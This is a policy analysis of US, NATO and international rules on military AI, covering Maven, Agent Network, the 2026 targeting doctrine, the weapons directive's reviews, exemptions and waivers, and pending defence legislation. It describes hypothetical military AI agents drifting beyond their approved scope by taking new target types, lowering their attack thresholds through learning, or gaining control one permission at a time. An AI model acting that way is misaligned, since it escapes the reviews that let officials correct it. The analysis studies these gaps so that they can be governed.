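The Pentagon describes its main AI projects for planning and targeting as support for human decisions, so the weapons directive does not cover them. Maven, the most established of these projects, was built by the software company Palantir. It gives commanders a digital map that combines data from many sources, and every combatant command uses it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided in March 2026 to make it a program of record, which gives it stable funding. CSIS calls it effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services. Maven is designed for intelligence and targeting, which keeps it well short of the campaign agent, but the Pentagon wants to use it for more.

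Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, is closer in subject to the campaign agent because it concerns planning. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Thunderforge combines intelligence with battlefield sensor data to speed up analysis and help commanders choose, while leaving them the final authority over weapons. These aims do not imply that the software pursues a goal of its own between requests.

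Agent Network, one of seven "pace-setting" projects in the January 2026 AI strategy, has the broadest stated aims, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. The Pentagon announced its launch in late June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, and Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply technology.

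The announcement also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, the system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But the statement describes the system at launch and does not commit the Department of War to keeping it that way. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight, but the directive's test requirements would not apply to a system that is not a weapon. Suppliers' usage policies would not make up for this either, because the department now buys AI on "any lawful use" terms.

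Continuous scanning is a step towards open-endedness because the agents work without waiting for a question. They have no stopping point, but they have few ways to act as long as they only present options. The danger would grow if the department gave them control of other systems one permission at a time, since no single permission would necessarily look like the creation of a weapon.

Those permissions could be hard to track. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and letting staff build their own, and that monitoring how each one performs is a major challenge. The article, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), concludes that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

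### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Military doctrine is also changing to give AI a larger role before anyone makes a decision. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised version of Joint Targeting, its guide to how American forces find, choose and strike targets. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg saw it and reported on it in June. Under the existing procedures, a person starts each action. Under the revision, AI could start some steps while a person supervises, according to Amoussou's account of Bloomberg's report. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed several years of work and drew on recent operations. A defence official said the Pentagon's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously.

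The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announces a new edition of the service's own targeting publication, released on 1 May. The new edition incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm. The announcement does not mention AI in connection with targeting, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bloomberg's account.

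If AI only starts a search or assembles a file on a possible target, the weapon that later strikes the target remains semi-autonomous. But it matters a good deal whether an open-ended agent may start new rounds of targeting. When a person has to begin each round, a campaign ends if nobody begins another. This was the main check on the imagined swarm, which needed a new decision every morning. If software can begin the next round, an officer has to intervene to end the campaign.

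### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

The update to the directive that President Trump ordered in June has prompted proposals to close this gap. In a July 2026 paper, CSIS argues that targeting software should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. It bases part of its case on Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides and the software that assigns them tasks increasingly determines how well they fight. CSIS also cites Trump's memorandum in support, because it treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires both AI systems and the munitions they direct to be controllable.

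CSIS's argument is convincing for an agent that tasks weapons directly. Its proposed definition would remove the incentive to present such an agent as a separate product, and would subject the agent to the directive's testing and deactivation requirements. But the definition still covers only agents that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so it would exclude a campaign agent that waits for a two-second approval. Elsewhere the paper says the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That would include the waiting agent, but perhaps also software that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase. Neither wording would cover cyber agents unless the Pentagon also deleted the exclusion for them in paragraph 1.1.b.

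A Just Security article published the same month argues that the directive needs only sharper definitions, not a wholesale overhaul. It calls on the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, state which weapons belong in which category, and clarify where AI agents fit. Keeping the existing categories has practical advantages, because officers and companies already use them and many current disputes concern weapons that clearly fit them.

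Sharper definitions would help with the swarm that hunts for scattered tanks. They would help less with the campaign agent, because the Pentagon would have to decide whether the directive covers planning software, and including it would widen the directive's scope. Just Security acknowledges that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon. Its disagreement with CSIS is therefore narrower than it first appears, and is mainly about whether to change the central definition or add to the rules around it.

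The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, whether or not the AI counts as a weapon. The bill lists operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (working out what weapons a target requires). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Clark called this a "big change". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight but warned that controls could be slow to loosen as the technology improves.

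The House wording fits the campaign agent best, because it covers the agent whether or not an officer approves each strike. It would probably also cover a false report of a retreat if the agent proposed the report as part of an attack plan. But the wording calls only for guidelines and does not specify their content. The Pentagon could respond with rules on training and record-keeping that let the agent maximize whatever its developers had chosen.

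### What NATO's principles and the Declaration reach

NATO's principles and the Political Declaration apply to military AI in general, so they do not have this gap. The Declaration's description of AI includes both software that acts digitally and software that runs physical machines. A state that follows either text should therefore define and test the use of a planner or cyber agent, and be able to respond if it behaves in unintended ways. In the power-line example, that commitment applies whether the agent uses a munition or a network intrusion.

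The Declaration also addresses hurried approval more directly than the American directive. It calls on states to train people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The directive also requires training, but only for weapons, and does not mention automation bias. NATO's principle on responsibility more generally calls for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.

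These commitments are broad but much less demanding than the directive. Neither text sets limits on time or area, or requires officials to examine how the software chooses targets. Training people to resist automation bias is useful, but a trained officer still cannot properly check 200 recommendations in an hour. A state could provide the training, leave the pace unchanged and reasonably say that it had followed the Declaration.

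NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and the alliance's principles apply to that system as they would to an armed drone. If NATO later connected it to agents that planned whole campaigns, the principles would require well-defined use cases for those agents but would not require their goals to have an endpoint.

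## Who approves, who can waive, and how binding the rules are

Many clauses in the three texts are loose enough that a strict official could reject the campaign agent and a lenient one could accept it. The outcome therefore depends on who those officials are, whether a developer can avoid needing their approval, and how easily governments can change the rules. The US directive names the officials who must approve a system, while NATO's principles and the Declaration leave approval to each state's own procedures.

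### Six signatures from four officials

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials at two stages, before formal development begins and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Any one of the three can stop a weapon at either stage by withholding approval.

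Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, in which engineers show that their basic design is sound. The officials can therefore examine how a weapon will choose its targets before the department has paid for most of the engineering. A working group with members from ten offices, including lawyers, testers and AI specialists, supports the officials and, when asked, advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs review. Breaking Defense described it as a central clearinghouse for this reason.

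The Department of Defense has the officials verify seven points at each review. They look mainly at designs and plans before development, and at the finished weapon's trial results before fielding.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets people exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise it |
| Time and area | The design respects the limits | No separate check |
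| Risks to non-targets | Design and concept of employment account for them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist | Results exist, and developers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI Ethical Principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

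The check on risks to non-targets gives officials their best grounds for questioning how a swarm is scored, but it is listed only for the review before development. Suppose they approve a design that deducts 19 points for each wrong hit, and the developer later reduces the penalty to 1 point. The list for the fielding review doesn't require them to re-examine the penalty, although they could do so through the legal review.

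When the department buys a finished weapon, the check before development may never happen. Paragraph 4.1 requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field, which suggests that a finished product needs only the review before fielding. Such purchases may become more common, because the White House told agencies in June 2026 to adapt commercial and open-source AI.

The three vetoes also give less protection than three independent ones would, because all three officials rely on the same working group. If each official had a 40% chance of noticing and rejecting a dangerous score, and they judged independently, at least one would reject it 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% of the time. But if the working group's briefing leaves out the score, all three will probably miss it, and the true figure will be closer to 40%.

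### Weapons that need no senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon, which then go through only the ordinary procedures for buying arms:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
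- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the systems exempt from senior review may select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. The ship gun is exempt because it defends a crewed ship against missiles. The hypothetical swarm needs senior review because it searches for howitzers to attack and doesn't defend anything.

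A developer might argue that the swarm falls under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. If enemy artillery were shelling an army's robot supply trucks, the developer could describe the swarm as defending the trucks by destroying howitzers within range of the road. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships and staffed bases, this one mentions neither "local defense" nor time-critical attacks. A strict official would answer that a 90-minute search of 60 square kilometres is an attack, but the directive does not specify where defence ends.

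The exemption for jamming matters more for open-ended agents because it doesn't require an operator to supervise the weapon. An agent that controlled only jammers could try to suppress as much enemy radio traffic as possible along a whole front for as long as the war lasted. It would still need testing, and the time-and-area clause would apply to each engagement, but no senior official would have to approve it. The jamming might also cause harm, for example if ambulances used the same frequencies.

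All four exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon. Programme offices have to document why a weapon qualifies before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover, so a crew that wanted its ship's gun to select targets ashore would have to submit the gun for senior review.

### Replanning, learning and new models

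Substantial changes to an approved weapon, such as new algorithms or target sets, require a new senior review. This rule works well when engineers modify the weapon, but an AI agent can change its behaviour without an engineer modifying it.

Suppose the campaign agent has spent a month jamming radars and one night turns to power stations. Its software and mission have not changed, so the new plan alone would not trigger a review, but the new kind of target might. Power stations would fall outside an approval that listed radars and radio masts, but within one that covered "anything that supports the enemy's ability to fight". A developer who expects the agent to surprise people therefore has a reason to request the broadest approval officials will grant.

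Timing is also a difficulty because senior officials need time to conduct a new review, while the agent may change targets in seconds. The rule can restrain the agent only if its software blocks every target outside the approved set until the officials have met.

Learning is easier to fit into the rule because it changes the software. Suppose the swarm learns from each mission and lowers the certainty it requires before an attack by one percentage point a night, from 95% to 50% over 45 nights. The directive's baseline for a modified weapon is the version that officials approved, not the previous night's version, so by the end an official could point to a 45-point difference, even though no single change looks substantial.

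Someone has to measure that difference first. Before fielding, the officials verify that monitoring will catch changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use", a list that does not include changes a weapon makes to itself. Another clause requires monitoring changes to the system's design, but a programme office could argue that learned behaviour is part of the design it already approved.

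New language models could instead trigger too many reviews. If an agent received a new model every month and each one counted as a substantially different algorithm, that agent alone would require 24 reviews and 72 signatures a year. The officials would more likely approve a range of future models in advance, so replacing the model would no longer trigger a review.

### The waiver for urgent military need

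Under paragraph 4.2, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver can remove both senior reviews. The testing duties, the legal review and the time-and-area clause still apply, but the check on risks to non-targets no longer does, because it exists only as part of senior review.

There is a good case for such a clause. If an enemy began attacking American bases with a new kind of drone, commanders might need an interceptor within weeks, and people could die if approval were slow. But a campaign agent would also seem most urgently needed at the start of a war, when officials would have the least time to consider what it might do.

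The waiver also weakens each official's veto. If the under secretary for policy refuses to approve a weapon during the review, the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary to waive that review. The deputy secretary would have to find the need urgent, but the directive does not define "urgent."

It also sets no time limit on waivers that allow autonomous weapons to be fielded without senior review, and it does not require a review afterwards. On paper, President Trump's June memorandum is stricter about a different kind of exception. Agencies may keep a contract for at most a year with an AI supplier whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the memorandum's AI policy, and they must report the exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

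There is no public tally of reviews, refusals or waivers. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Congress should know more than the public, because its defence act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

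Even a public count of approvals would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the military has few autonomous weapons, that officials refuse most of them, or that developers design weapons to qualify for an exemption. Outsiders would also need the number of applications and refusals, and ideally the reasons for the decisions. Without these, they cannot tell whether the officials who would judge a campaign agent tend to be strict or lenient.

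### A policy that the department can rewrite

The directive is an internal Pentagon order, not a statute. It binds staff through the chain of command, and an official who ignored it could face discipline, but outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it in court. The deputy secretary's signature alone was enough to replace the 2012 version in 2023. Congress doesn't vote on such changes, although a law from late 2023 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of making one. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons and pointed out that it is valid only for a limited period.

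NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, greatly shortens that period by requiring a review every year. According to CSIS, the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

Yearly reviews of the directive could help with AI agents, since the department could clarify within months whether planning software counts as a weapon. They could also gradually weaken the rules. A weapon that takes five years to develop might pass its first review under one version of the directive and its second after five revisions.

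The update was due within 90 days, by 3 September, but was still not public on 2 December. Vincent reported that day on the Pentagon's plans for its new Autonomous Warfare Command without mentioning the update. The department may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it.

The new Autonomous Warfare Command gives the department a practical reason to revise the directive, which requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit their weapons for senior review. Defense Secretary Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying its own weapons. The directive would apply to it, as it does to every combatant command, but does not yet require it to submit weapons for review. The command's organisers plan to go ahead even if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Their memo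 of 30 November notes that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

NSPM-11 also replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024 (Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, 2026). The replacement may matter more for the campaign agent than the directive does, because the 2024 memorandum applied to national security AI whether or not it was part of a weapon. Its companion framework prohibited some uses, including removing human control over nuclear launch decisions, and set minimum risk-management practices for uses it classed as high-impact.

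Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". In their place, he ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120 days. Officials are to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so some rules that would apply to a campaign agent may stay secret.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum supports constitutional rights only in words. The memorandum does call for "rigorous" testing of national security AI, and commanders remain accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties. But like the directive, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

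### Senator Gallego's questions

In a June letter, Senator Gallego put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by 26 June. Besides raising concerns about rushed testing, he asked whether the Pentagon had studied how an enemy might provoke an accident. If an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country's government might close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy could gain more from tricking the weapon than from destroying it.

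Gallego also asked how often the United States briefs allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how the department would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, which come from software the directive does not cover. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's existing organisation for such weapons, has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. No public reply is known. The department is not obliged to answer a single senator's letter, but it must keep a safeguard if a statute requires it.

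### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could give parts of the directive the force of law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate version would write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer drop senior review in a yearly update. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and that the weapons have fail-safes for manual control and keep records of target selection "data and logic". Investigators could use those records to see how heavily a swarm's score penalised wrong hits. A new repository would collect reports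 of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help testers find patterns that no single unit could see.

The bill prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. None of the three policy texts contains an outright exclusion like this, but the exclusion is narrow. The bill would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. A campaign agent could therefore recommend a nuclear strike as long as a person decided on the launch.

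None of these provisions would require an agent to have a stopping point. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee also makes the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that systems work as anticipated. That same year, the Pentagon asked to cut the director's office's budget by two-thirds.

The Senate rules are more detailed and would have a firmer legal basis than the House guidelines for planning and targeting software. A final act that combined the two versions could apply the Senate's rules to the campaign agent even if the agent only recommended strikes. Negotiators might instead choose the weaker wording from each.

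Congress was still working on the bill in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both committees. In an undated update, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) described the act as "almost done". As of early December, neither version of the AI provisions appears to have become law.

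### NATO's principles in national hands

NATO has no equivalent of senior review. Its 32 members own most of the alliance's weapons and approve them under their own laws, so each government decides how to carry out the principles. Britain's defence ministry, for example, published its own directive on dependable AI in November 2024. No NATO official can stop an ally from fielding an agent, and the principles include no penalty for governments that ignore them.

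NATO's Data and AI Review Board helps members apply the alliance's principles. Defence ministers set it up in October 2022, and it first met in February 2023. Its first major task was to develop a certification standard that developers and military organisations could use to check new AI projects against those principles and international law. The board also gives governments a place to compare their methods.

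A certification standard could make the vague requirement of "well-defined use cases" much more useful, for instance by having every developer state a system's targets, environment and stopping point. But each member would still make its own decision, with the standard as a guide. If one ally set a swarm's penalty for wrong hits at 1 and its neighbour set it at 19, both could send their swarms to the same NATO operation and claim to have followed the same six principles.

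NATO has more control over jointly owned systems, such as its version of Maven. Members generally make alliance decisions by consensus, so any member could block the use of that system to direct strikes. A single government could also block a stricter version of the principles.

### The Declaration and the A Coruña summit

The Political Declaration relies even more on good will. States that endorse it promise to follow its measures and make their commitment public, but nobody checks whether they do. A state can also abandon it without notice, because it is not a treaty.

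The Declaration led to practical work in its first year. The United States hosted a meeting of endorsing states in Maryland in March 2024, and governments formed three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which includes testing. Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, and Austria led the one on oversight. The groups let officials compare training and test methods without first agreeing on which weapons to ban.

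American interest seems to have faded since the change of administration in January 2025. The clearest sign is that the United States did not endorse the closing text of the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The text sets out 20 non-binding principles that affirm human responsibility for AI weapons and call for risk assessment, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but not China.

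Support was broader at the earlier summits. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 call to action from The Hague, and about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the 2024 text from Seoul. The United States' refusal in 2026 does not cancel its endorsement of the Declaration, which is a separate document, but the refusal leaves the Declaration without much leadership from the government that wrote it.

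### Whether soft rules are worth having

The best argument for non-binding rules is that states can agree on them quickly. The Declaration went from launch to a revised text in nine months and had 58 endorsers a year later, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. States that would never sign a treaty may still agree to test AI carefully or train officers not to trust it too readily.

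Soft rules can also create lasting habits. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that has coordinated limits on missile exports since 1987, is not a treaty, but its members wrote its control lists into national export laws that bind companies. NATO's certification standard or the Declaration's working groups could have a similar effect if procurement offices demanded the same test evidence from every supplier.

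The missile regime also shows the main weakness of this approach, which is that governments can reinterpret the rules to suit themselves. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat many large drones as less sensitive than the regime's rules implied, so that American companies could sell more of them. Other members could object but could not take the case to court. A government that wanted a campaign agent badly enough could reinterpret "well-defined uses" in the same way.

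Some critics see a problem beyond enforcement. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing international law governs human decisions and that AI weapons need rules that go beyond individual human intent. He cites autonomous weapons that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. His argument also applies to the directive, because its limits on time, area and risks to non-targets depend on what commanders intend. If an agent kills people by taking a step no commander thought of, investigators have little basis for applying a rule based on intent.

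A treaty that required "explicit, well-defined uses" would be binding, but like the Declaration it would leave open how narrow a use must be. A court or a meeting of the parties might eventually settle that question. States can also withdraw from treaties, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the convention that bans anti-personnel mines.

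But those five governments had to announce their decision and wait six months before it took effect, which gave their parliaments, allies and neighbours time to respond. A change to the Pentagon's directive can take effect the day an official signs it, and Congress may not find out for another 30 days.
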